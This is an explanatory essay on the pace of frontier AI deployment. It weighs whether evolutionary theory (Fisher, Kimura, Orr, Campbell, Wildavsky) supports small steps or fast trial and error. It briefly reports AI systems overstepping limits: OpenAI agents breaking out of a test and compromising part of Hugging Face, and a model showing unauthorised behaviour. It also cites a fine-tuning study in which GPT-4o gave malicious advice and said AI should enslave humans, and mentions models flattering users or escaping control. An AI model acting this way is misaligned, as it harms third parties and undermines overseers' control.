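# How fast to deploy AI, and what the comparison with evolution supports

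## The dispute over how fast to release AI

The pace of AI deployment is how soon a developer puts a new AI system to use, for how many people, and with what checks along the way. Deployment means use on real tasks by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. It is separate from training, which gives a model its abilities and has its own timetable. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at the time, because nobody has much experience with anything like them.

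Suppose a company has such a model and it has passed the company's tests. The company could release it to every customer, give it to twenty firms and study how they use it, sell it without the functions that worry its security staff, or keep it in-house for another three months. It isn't obvious which of these is the careful choice, because tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. A model kept in-house may therefore have faults that nobody finds, while releasing it to everyone reveals its faults by letting them affect users.

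OpenAI faced a version of this choice in September 2026, and within four weeks it gave two different answers to what looks like the same question. In *Path to Astra*, it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which it defines as being able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI went ahead with a limited release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Later that month it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

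### What "fast" and "slow" run together

A developer who sets the pace of a release is really setting four things, and can set each of them separately.

The speed of AI release can mean how soon a model comes out, which is the obvious sense, or how large a jump in capability it brings. OpenAI waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4 so that it could study the model. In its list of releases, OpenAI dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and describes it as near Astra's level at a fifth of the price. Sol came out quickly, but the jump in capability was small because Astra was already in use.

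Releases also differ in how many people they expose at once. About 20 organisations reportedly had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow*. Finally, developers differ in how long they watch a model before taking another step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

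Suppose one developer gives a model to fifty firms on the day it works and watches for three months before adding more. Another tests its model for three months and then opens it to a hundred million people in an afternoon. The first developer releases earlier, but if both models have a fault that takes a month of use to notice, the fault reaches fifty firms in the first case and a hundred million people in the second. Similarly, a developer that ships a slight improvement every week and never stops to look at the results ends up making a large jump in capability without checking its effects.

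### Training, internal use, release and adoption

"Pace" also covers four activities that can run at different speeds: training a model, using it inside the company that developed it, releasing it to the public, and adopting it at the firms that buy it. News reports often don't distinguish between them.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in one essay. Rojas (2026) explained in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved pretraining of its next model, the early stage of training, from November to January, while its current models stayed available. Amodei also described a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and a limit on its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay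 for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted both passages but mistakenly presented the six-week pretraining delay as a delay to a model's release. The difference matters because delaying pretraining postpones a model that does not yet exist, while pausing release keeps an existing model from the public but may leave the developer free to use it.

A company's internal use of AI can grow quickly while the public waits for a release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the median researcher's daily use of AI agents at $2,400, at list prices, in October 2026, the month after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That was 62% more than in September. The figure measures spending and doesn't show which models the researchers used, but it suggests that the company had not slowed down in every area.

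For this reason ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes policies that slow the growth of capability, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, from holding finished models longer before release, which it does not call pacing. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies do this while research continues, the gap will widen between what developers have and what anyone outside has seen.

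Slowing public release also does not prevent harm that starts before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard pointed out that the break-in happened during cybersecurity evaluations and involved no consumer product.

Developers have little control over how quickly others adopt their models. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to find out where it helps, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for the model's errors, which may take years after the model goes on sale. But a software company that has already built its product on one model can switch all its customers to the next version overnight. Slow adoption gives people time to notice faults, but nobody planned it as a safeguard or can rely on it.

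### Kinds of release

*Rapid release* means giving a system to many users soon after it works, and correcting faults as they appear.

*Staged release* means giving one system to successively larger groups and checking, before each expansion, whether to stop. A company that adds customers week by week because it is short of servers is growing slowly, but this isn't staged release because it has no such checks.

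In *iterative deployment*, a developer releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses its experience with each to prepare the next. The phrase is OpenAI's, and in a 2023 statement of its plans the company said the purpose was to avoid situations in which society has only one chance to get things right. A developer can combine iterative deployment with staged release by releasing each model in stages, but it can also release each model to everyone on the first day and still call the practice iterative.

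The history of the term is in dispute. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the company's 2019 decision to initially withhold its language model GPT-2 as the product of an outlook it has since given up. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history.

*Restricted release* means giving only selected and vetted users access to a system, or to its riskier functions, without promising to widen access later. The Straits Times noted that, as of September 2026, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public for reasons similar to those behind OpenAI's caution over Astra.

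A *pause* is a temporary stop to training, testing or release. Some pauses are short. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Others have a condition for resuming, like Anthropic's wait for better classifiers. A pause with neither an end date nor a condition is hard to distinguish from a permanent stop.

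### The main positions

Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, argues without reservation for releasing AI early and learning from use. Drawing on the ethos of open-source software, he told an IBM podcast that the best course is to put everything out, let everybody discover the true problems, and then fix them. OpenAI takes a more cautious position. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, when the company's own staff used it, failed in ways its tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, restored limited access, and concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment. The episode does support learning from use, but it is weaker evidence for wide release, because a small internal group was enough to find the problem.

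Amodei is the most prominent advocate of going forward in stages, with checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but said he did not mean a halt to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. His proposed law goes well beyond staged release. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, outside bodies would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or sale.

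Others want developers to stop at some point until they can show that continuing is safe. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that all developers agree on a capability ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. This would be a conditional, future stop, which is milder than the demand to end the technology altogether that Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counted among the reactions to Amodei's first essay. Amodei's view depends on Anthropic being able to build such systems safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how the company would find out in time if it could not.

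Finally, some people would leave the pace largely to markets and ordinary rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, comes closest to stating this view in full in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. It argues that AI continues a ninety-year development of digital technology whose benefits have far outweighed its harms, so the case for stringent regulation fails, though ITIF does expect rules and practices to evolve as problems appear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the present race between a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He also opposes letting Amodei set the pace, because Amodei's company is currently winning.

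These positions overlap, and people move between them. OpenAI defends learning from use, but its *People must remain in control of the future* would allow progress past each capability threshold only with proof of sufficient safeguards. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable because researchers can learn so much from current models. Others want the means to slow down but are not yet asking for a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

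### A standard, and the appeal to evolution

These positions can be judged by whether they would bring more benefit over time without losing the ability to correct mistakes. A release that brings benefits this month may prevent larger benefits later if it causes an accident or a public backlash. Rao (2026) makes this point in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Mistakes can be corrected only if somebody notices them while it is still possible to withdraw the system and repair the damage.

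By this standard, a long list of releases proves little, and so does a clean safety record, which a developer could get by releasing nothing. Someone who favors fast release may object that the second half of the standard lets caution override any benefit. The objection has some merit, but people who can no longer correct their mistakes will also lose benefits later, so even someone who counts only benefits has a reason to protect the ability to correct them. The standard alone does not settle how much benefit to give up for that ability when the danger of losing it is small or unknown.

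Both sides look to evolution for help. One side says that evolution improves living things through small, local changes to what already works, so AI should advance by small steps too. The other says that evolution improves living things through a great many trials, most of which fail, so developers should release quickly and let the failures show what to keep. (ITIF's "evolutionary" is a looser word for gradual change and involves no claim about biology.)

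Whether biology supports either claim is the first thing to find out. Someone with a model to release will then need answers to more practical questions, starting with the one that most affects the rest:

1. Can people undo a mistake once the system is in use?
2. What can they learn only by using the system, and what can they learn by waiting?
3. What does delay cost, and who bears the cost?
4. How large should each step be?
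5. Will an accident teach the right lesson, and in time?
6. What should a careful developer do if its rivals do not slow down?

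## The evolutionary argument for small steps

The evolutionary argument for caution is that many parts of a living thing depend on each other. An eye works only if its lens, retina and nerves fit together, so a large random change will almost certainly damage it, while a small one has some chance of improving it. An AI model and the institutions that use it also have many interdependent parts, so by this argument developers should make small changes and check the result of each before making more.

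In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the English statistician Ronald Fisher put the biological half of this argument in mathematical form. His account took up no more than a page, according to Tenaillon's *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (2014), and biologists made little use of it before the 1990s.

### Fisher's model of a random step

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each of its n independent traits. At one point in this space, the optimum, every trait has the best value for the organism's surroundings. Fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing, falls with distance from the optimum, equally in all directions. Fisher asked how likely a mutation is to bring the organism closer to the optimum if the organism starts at distance z from it and the mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random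 direction.

Split the mutation into a part that points straight at the optimum, of length c (negative if it points away), and a part that goes sideways. By Pythagoras the sideways part has a squared length of r² − c², so the square of the new distance is

(z − c)² + (r² − c²) = z² − 2zc + r²

This is less than z² only if c is greater than r²/2z. A mutation that moves the organism towards the optimum can therefore still leave it worse off if it also moves it too far sideways.

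The next thing to find is how large c tends to be. The squares of the mutation's n components add up to r², and a random direction favours none of them, so each square averages r²/n. When n is above about ten, c follows a bell curve closely, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of r/√n. The chance that it exceeds r²/2z is then

P(the step helps) ≈ 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n / 2z

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At x = 0.1 the step helps about 46% of the time, at x = 1 about 16%, and at x = 2 about 2%. The chance never reaches one half.

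The formula depends on the number of traits, n, through √n. With more traits, a random step can go in more directions perpendicular to the direction of the optimum, so less of the step points toward the optimum. The table applies the formula to steps of three sizes, each given as a share of the organism's distance from the optimum.

| Size of step | 25 traits | 100 traits | 400 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
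| 1% of the distance | 49% | 48% | 46% |
| 10% of the distance | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 40% of the distance | 16% | 2% | 0.003% |

The smallest step has close to a 50% chance of being an improvement in every column. The largest step is unlikely to help with 25 traits and has almost no chance of helping with 400.

A mutation is also more likely to help an organism that is far from its optimum, because such an organism has less adaptation to lose. Tenaillon cites experiments on viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations helped very badly adapted strains, while the experimenters detected none that helped well-adapted ones. If the comparison with AI holds, an untested change is less likely to improve a system that already works well than one that works badly.

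### Why the smallest steps are not the best

Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small mutations. This doesn't follow, because his formula gives the chance that a mutation helps, not how much it helps. That chance is highest when the mutation is so small that it has almost no effect.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura corrected Fisher's argument in 1983. A new mutation begins in one individual, which may die young or leave no offspring for unrelated reasons. The chance that a helpful mutation survives is roughly twice the advantage it gives, so one that raises fitness by 1% disappears about 98 times in 100. Larger improvements arise less often but survive more often. For a rough calculation, suppose that the chance of survival grows in proportion to the size of the step. Multiplying size by the chance of helping gives 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046 for a step at x = 0.1, 0.16 for a step at x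 = 1, and 0.046 again for a step at x = 2. The middle step is therefore more than three times as likely as either of the others to both help and survive. In *Gradualism, Natural Selection, and the Randomness of Mutation* (2023), the philosophers Maxwell and Sober take Kimura's work to show that Fisher's argument for gradual evolution was mistaken.

Kimura looked at one step at a time. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, simulated populations taking a series of steps. Each step left the population closer to the optimum, facing the same problem on a smaller scale. The sizes of the mutations that spread through the population followed a nearly exponential curve, with many small mutations, fewer medium ones and a handful of large ones. The largest was on average far bigger than Fisher's argument implied.

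Breeders and geneticists have found large steps in real organisms too. Orr reports that insects in at least three orders became resistant to one insecticide through the same single change in one gene, and that the differences between maize and its wild ancestor trace to as few as five regions of the genome. Sceptics had objected that people imposed unnaturally harsh selection in such cases. Orr answered with natural examples, such as fruit flies' resistance to parasitic wasps, but admitted that biologists had too few of them.

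No step size is best in general. According to Tenaillon, adaptation is fastest with large mutations far from the optimum and with small ones near it. This result is hard to apply to AI because developers have no idea how far away the optimum is.

Engineers who use evolution as a design method get around this by using the success rate of their changes in place of the distance to the optimum. In the simplest kind of evolutionary computing, a program keeps one design, changes it at random, and adopts the new version if it is better. Ingo Rechenberg, a pioneer of the method, proposed the one-fifth rule for setting the size of the changes, and others found it independently. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) says to make the changes larger if more than a fifth of them bring an improvement, and smaller if fewer do. A common version multiplies the size of the changes by some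 factor after each success and divides it by the fourth root of that factor after each failure, so that one success and four failures cancel out.

*Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) explains that the fraction is a compromise between two test problems. The first is Fisher's landscape, where quality depends only on the distance from a single best point. The best success rate there is about 0.27, which corresponds to x ≈ 0.6 in Fisher's formula. With 100 traits, each step should then cover about 12% of the remaining distance, and nearly three quarters of the steps will fail. The second problem is a narrow corridor, where a lower success rate works best.

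A failure in these programs does almost no harm. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) measures a search by the number of designs evaluated, and the programs it studies use only the ranking of those designs. A slightly worse design and a disastrous one each count as one failure, and the program discards both. The rule that frequent success means the steps are too small is therefore a sensible guide for experiments that a developer can discard in the same way. It is a bad guide for a company whose releases nearly all succeed, because failed releases reach users and some of the failures may be beyond repair.

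### When the optimum moves, or there are several

Orr's result that adaptation takes large steps followed by small ones depends on the optimum staying fixed. Maxwell and Sober argue that the result supports a form of gradualism in that case, but counts against gradualism if the optimum shifts substantially while the population evolves. More complex organisms take smaller steps when the optimum is fixed, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that they take larger ones when it moves. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the population is further from the optimum by the time one arrives.

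A drug can shift the optimum for a virus. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared influenza grown with and without the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The most helpful mutation it estimated had a selective advantage of 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it, as expected if the drug had left the virus further from its optimum. The best design for an AI system also shifts as attackers find new methods and users find new purposes, so a misuse filter that improves by 1% a month may still fall behind new attacks.

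Fisher's model also leaves out the possibility of getting stuck on a lower peak. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes the model as a smooth landscape with a single peak, and the functions that Auger and Hansen study likewise have no strict local optimum other than the target. Where there are several peaks, a process that accepts only small improvements climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if there is a much higher one across the valley.

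Interactions between parts make a series of small steps more likely to end on a mediocre peak, though they also make a large random step more dangerous. In a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which Tenaillon describes, each gene's effect depends on some number of other genes. When that number is zero, the landscape has one peak, and as it rises, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks. How often living things get stuck on a mediocre peak is uncertain. Tenaillon points out that separate populations in most laboratory experiments converge on similar fitness, which is hard to reconcile with many peaks of different heights. It is even harder to find out whether AI developers are on a local peak, because they would have to build a quite different kind of system to see if it was better.

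### Changes that stay local and changes that spread

Even a large mutation begins in one organism. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors built a different argument for caution on this fact in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They contrast bottom-up tinkering with top-down engineering. In nature, a new variety appears in one place, and its numbers grow only gradually as it is tested under local conditions. Oceans, mountains and differences in climate limit its spread. If it is harmful, it usually dies out near where it arose. They count traditional plant breeding as bottom-up too, because breeders' mistakes also die out locally.

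Genetically modified crops are their main example of the opposite. Seed companies can put one engineered variety into fields across a continent within a few years, and by 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. By the time anyone noticed a defect in such a crop, it would already be widely planted.

The contrast arguably fits AI better than it fits crops. Customers of an AI product usually all run the same model, so a flaw in it causes a *correlated failure*, in which the same fault appears in many places at once. A change that is very small by Fisher's measure can therefore be very large by Taleb's.

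Taleb and his co-authors add that harm tends to grow faster than the shock that causes it. A person who falls ten metres suffers more than ten times the injury of a person who falls one metre. This argument for small steps doesn't depend on the steps being random, so it applies to engineers too. But it assumes time to recover between steps, because ten one-metre falls in a row can still be dangerous.

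The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised precautionary arguments for resting on a false belief that nature is benign. Taleb and his co-authors reply that their argument rests on life's record of surviving trillions of variations over three billion years, not on nature being benign. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because anyone able to inspect the record must live on a planet where life survived. The record would therefore look unbroken even if survival had been luck.

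Defenders of modified crops also point to the potato and other plants from the Americas, which Europeans introduced abruptly from the sixteenth century on without ecological disaster. Taleb and his co-authors reply that growers had developed these plants locally over a long time, and that one lucky outcome proves little about the next. The potato's later history is a problem for both sides. By the 1840s many of Ireland's poor lived on a single variety, which farmers grew from pieces of the previous crop, so the plants were nearly copies of each other. Blight destroyed them, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. No engineer had designed those potatoes; the damage came from dependence on one uniform crop. Taleb and his co-authors recognise this danger but treat it as milder when the crop has a long history. For AI, this suggests asking how many people depend on one model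 before asking whether its developer built it by trial and error or from a plan.

Nature has also produced global harm from local steps. Taleb and his co-authors concede that mass extinctions happen over millions of years, but some of those may have had outside causes such as meteors. The oxygenation of the atmosphere is harder to reconcile with their argument. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria began to build up in the air. These microbes had evolved a form of photosynthesis that uses water and gives off oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, since microbes leave few fossils, but the chemistry of the air and surface waters changed worldwide.

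Each change in those microbes was local, and selection tested only whether it helped the microbes that carried it. The changes harmed other organisms through the atmosphere they all shared. Life adapted to this extremely slow process, and animals could not exist without it, which is somewhat reassuring on a scale of a hundred million years. But an AI company can cause the same kind of harm much faster if it checks only that each small release is good for its customers while damage accumulates elsewhere, for instance as what people read online becomes less reliable.

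### Society and AI as co-evolving

In its 2023 statement of plans, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition allows for "society and AI to co-evolve". It said people and institutions would have time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI also said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was very hard to plan without experience of real use.

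Two species co-evolve when each changes in response to the other, as flowers and pollinating insects do. Parasites and their hosts also co-evolve, so the process need not benefit both. Taleb and his co-authors give an example that supports OpenAI's concern about sudden arrivals. A pathogen that kills its host too quickly cannot spread, so pathogens tend to become less deadly to a species they have long lived in, though smallpox stayed deadly for centuries. A meeting between two parties with no shared history is often dangerous, and several dangerous human diseases, including HIV, came from other animals.

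Co-evolution requires AI and society to be able to respond to each other. OpenAI followed Astra with the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol within a month, and no legislature could have reacted to the first before the second arrived. When steps come that quickly, AI evolves without giving society time to adapt. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if misuse, disruption or an unsafe race shifted the balance of benefits and harms, but it named no measurement that would show this had happened.

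The idea is also hard to reconcile with Fisher's argument. If society keeps changing in response to AI, the best form of AI keeps changing too, and the biological case for small steps is weakest when the optimum moves substantially. Anyone who wants to use both arguments has to claim that the optimum moves slowly enough for small steps to keep up.

### What a small step would be in AI

Fisher measured a step by the change in an organism's traits, which can be large even when the change in its DNA is tiny. The insects that became resistant to insecticide needed only one changed building block in one protein. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) describes a relation between genes and traits in which different genes can produce the same traits, and the same genes can produce different ones.

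AI developers face a similar gap. They control the training data and method, but users encounter the resulting behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. A small, narrow change in training had produced a large, broad change in behaviour. Version numbers are no better a guide to how much behaviour will change. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although its name suggested a minor revision. A developer can call a step small only after measuring how the new system behaves, and only for the kinds of behaviour it measured.

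### Random steps and aimed ones

Nobody disputes Fisher's mathematical result within its assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that steps go in a random direction, and engineers aim their steps. By the same algebra, if a step points at an angle θ away from the optimum, then c = r cos θ, and the step helps whenever r is less than 2z cos θ, regardless of the number of traits. An engineer whose aim is off by 60 degrees still makes an improvement with any step shorter than the distance to the optimum. A random step in 100 dimensions does so much worse because it is typically almost sideways, about 84 degrees from either the optimum or the opposite direction.

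Complexity alone, then, is no reason to take small steps if you know the right direction. The reason to take them is not knowing it, and AI developers often don't. They aim at what they can measure, such as test scores and sales, and other traits change as a side effect, perhaps including the model's readiness to flatter users or to break a rule in its way. For traits that nobody is aiming at, Fisher's assumption that each step goes in a random direction is a fair approximation.

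An engineer can also aim at the wrong thing, which may be worse than not aiming, because random errors point in all directions and partly cancel out. If flattery wins users' approval, a developer that trains its models to win approval makes the same error with every update. Smaller steps will not correct the error, but they give people more chances to notice it before the model has changed much.

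## The evolutionary argument for fast trial and error

The evolutionary argument for speed, like the argument for small steps, starts from the premise that developers can't tell in advance which changes will help. If so, they should try many changes and keep the few that work. On this view, slow developers are more dangerous than fast ones because they run fewer trials and so discover fewer of their mistakes.

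### Campbell's scheme

In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that every process that produces new knowledge, from an animal learning to find food to a scientist thinking up a theory, works by "blind variation and selective retention". Psych Web's *Creativity* quotes his later list of three essentials: variation, such as mutations or an animal's exploratory movements; a process that selects among the variants by consistent criteria; and a mechanism that preserves or copies the selected variants, as chromosomes do in evolution and memory does in learning.

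A variation is blind to the extent that its maker does not know whether it will work, so a blind variation need not be random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he equated blindness with randomness for years, although Campbell never did. Simonton measures the opposite, "sightedness", by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the chance that the idea comes to mind at once, its eventual usefulness, and how much its maker already knew about that usefulness. If an engineer thinks of a solution immediately, knows it will work and is right, the solution scores 1 and the engineer learns nothing by trying it. If the engineer had no idea whether it would work, it scores 0, however carefully it was designed. Engineers who design deliberately can therefore still fall within Campbell's scheme.

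Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, drew the stronger conclusion that foresight is itself a product of past trial and error. On their account, something can come to fit its surroundings by luck or because something else guided it there, but the guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. If they are right, thinking can never wholly replace trials. But engineers can still use the foresight gained from earlier trials, and the argument does not imply that the next trials must take place on the public.

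Campbell's theory of creativity was about "thought trials", ideas that a person considers and mostly rejects before telling anyone. Simonton extended it to finished works and predicted that people who produce more works will have more successes but the same success rate. Several studies have challenged that prediction, and he now calls the extension misleading. Anyone who cites Campbell to support rapid release makes the same extension, from private ideas to released products.

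### Wildavsky on "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the argument to public safety. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he objected to the demand that a technology be guaranteed against error before anyone tries it. Nobody can give that guarantee for anything new, so the rule would stop all new activities, and he thought it would have stopped the steam engine.

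The first versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve as experience exposes their faults. Fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected, and developers cannot learn from a first version that was never built. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because it means ruling out one imagined danger after another. Small firms struggle to pay for this, so the work ends up in a few large organisations, where an unexpected failure is more likely to be a catastrophe.

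In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned these points into a theory with two strategies. Under *anticipation*, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, for instance by forbidding the sale of a drug. *Resilience* is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers after they appear, such as an industry's ability to invent drugs for new diseases. In the chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he argues that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, and how and how strongly to respond, and then do so. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky added that resilience needs general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can turn to problems they did not expect. They believed that societies based on constant, decentralised trial and error accumulate the most of these resources.

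*Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, calls this an "evolutionary" approach to a safer world. The evidence for it is mostly historical. The Econlib article reports that American death rates since 1900 have halved for accidents and fallen by 88% for pneumonia and influenza. These large gains came while industry was taking many risks. But over the same century governments also began to test drugs before sale and purify drinking water, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from resilience and how much from anticipation. In a 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman agreed that wealth makes people safer on average but doubted that a little more of it always does, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. He thought good risk management needed both resilience and anticipation.

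According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky was also an incrementalist, who expected gradual shifts in policy to produce fewer gross errors than radical experiments. He wanted many small trials, which is very different from a few very large AI releases.

### The exception for large-scale harm

Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already described such a case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, so people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they also noted that people can imagine endless disasters, and a society could use up its resources guarding against ones that never come.

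Wildavsky therefore had two tests for when to anticipate. One depends on how much people know about the danger, and the other on how far an error can spread. These tests may well conflict for a frontier model. Its faults could spread very widely, which makes resilience too risky, but nobody can list them in advance, which makes anticipation too hard.

In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that resilience relies on variety, and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, though he saw little danger of that at the time. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to predict which fault the reactors will have. For AI, the equivalent would be limiting how much depends on any one model while leaving developers free to try different ones.

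### Wildavsky's heirs on AI

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has used Wildavsky's book to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) takes three principles from him: uncertainty never goes away, safety and danger coexist in the same objects, and a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks (his "rule of sacrifice"). AEI concludes that safety and progress in AI are inseparable, and that open-source AI, which others can run and modify, should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy.

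The rule of sacrifice assumes that parts can fail without bringing down the whole. Open models let many people experiment independently, which supports AEI's conclusion, but a thousand products built on one open model share its faults. AEI does not discuss Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who regards existential risk from AI as one distant possibility among many. Cowen's view may be a reason to give the risk a low probability, but it does not help determine whether people could recover if such a catastrophe happened.

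Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, drew inspiration from *Searching for Safety* for his book *Permissionless Innovation* and has extended its framework to AI. He stresses that old hazards keep causing harm when rules make new trials harder. A ban on an unproven medical AI, for example, leaves patients exposed to the mistakes their doctors already make. This is a good argument when people can try again after a failure. But a large enough disaster may leave nobody to learn from it, so the case for planning in advance grows with the size of the possible harm.

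Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, takes a more moderate position. Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's contrast between *dynamism*, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, and *stasis*, a world in which people value stability and control. Toner sees a good deal of stasis in AI safety, citing the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, efforts to keep dangerous systems in few hands, and the brief push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. She fears that people might avert a disaster by concentrating power so heavily that only those who held it could experiment.

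This is not a case for releasing everything quickly. Toner thinks transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits and open models suit a dynamist, with some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases a frontier model openly. She also accepts that catastrophic misuse, or an AI system that escapes human control, could end dynamism altogether, and says she doesn't really have solutions.

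One reply to Toner is that dynamism needs a fairly predictable world. Postrel's rules for a dynamic society include lasting commitments and frameworks within which people can build competing sets of more specific rules, and both take time. If auditors need two years to agree on how to examine a kind of model, and developers replace that kind every six months, the audits that Toner wants will always be out of date. Someone who cares about dynamism in the rest of society may therefore want to slow its fastest-moving part. But whoever sets the limit gains some of the central power that Toner fears, so the reply works best for limits that are narrow and easy for outsiders to check.

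### What trial and error needs

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the core of the usual conditions as variation, heredity and differences in fitness. A plague can meet all three. They tell us when evolution will happen, but not when it is a good way to find safer technology. For that, trial and error needs more:

1. many independent trials;
2. failures that stay local;
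3. a way to keep what worked;
4. enough time for selection to act before the next change.

AI development has few independent trials. A flask of bacteria contains billions of cells, and each division is a separate chance for a new mutation. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they use similar methods and data and hire one another's staff. A hundred million people using one model make a very large number of observations, but all of the same design. The ways people use the model vary more. A school, a law firm and a farm may each try it in a dozen ways and drop most of them, which is fairly similar to evolution. The comparison therefore supports freedom to experiment with uses of a model better than it supports releasing the model quickly.

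The lack of independence also affects whether failures stay local. Suppose that any AI system has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault, and that a hundred hospitals each adopt one. If they choose separately built systems, about five hospitals will get a faulty one, and the others can take their patients and learn from what went wrong. If they all choose the same system, the average number of hospitals with a faulty system is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none has one and a 5% chance that they all do, leaving no working hospital nearby to take patients. Most of the time the shared system will look safe, and nobody will learn that such systems can have faults.

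A developer can copy an AI model exactly and store the old version in case the new one is worse, which no animal can do. This seems to make AI good at keeping what worked, but users mostly move on to new models, and a new model does not automatically inherit every correction its developer made to the last one.

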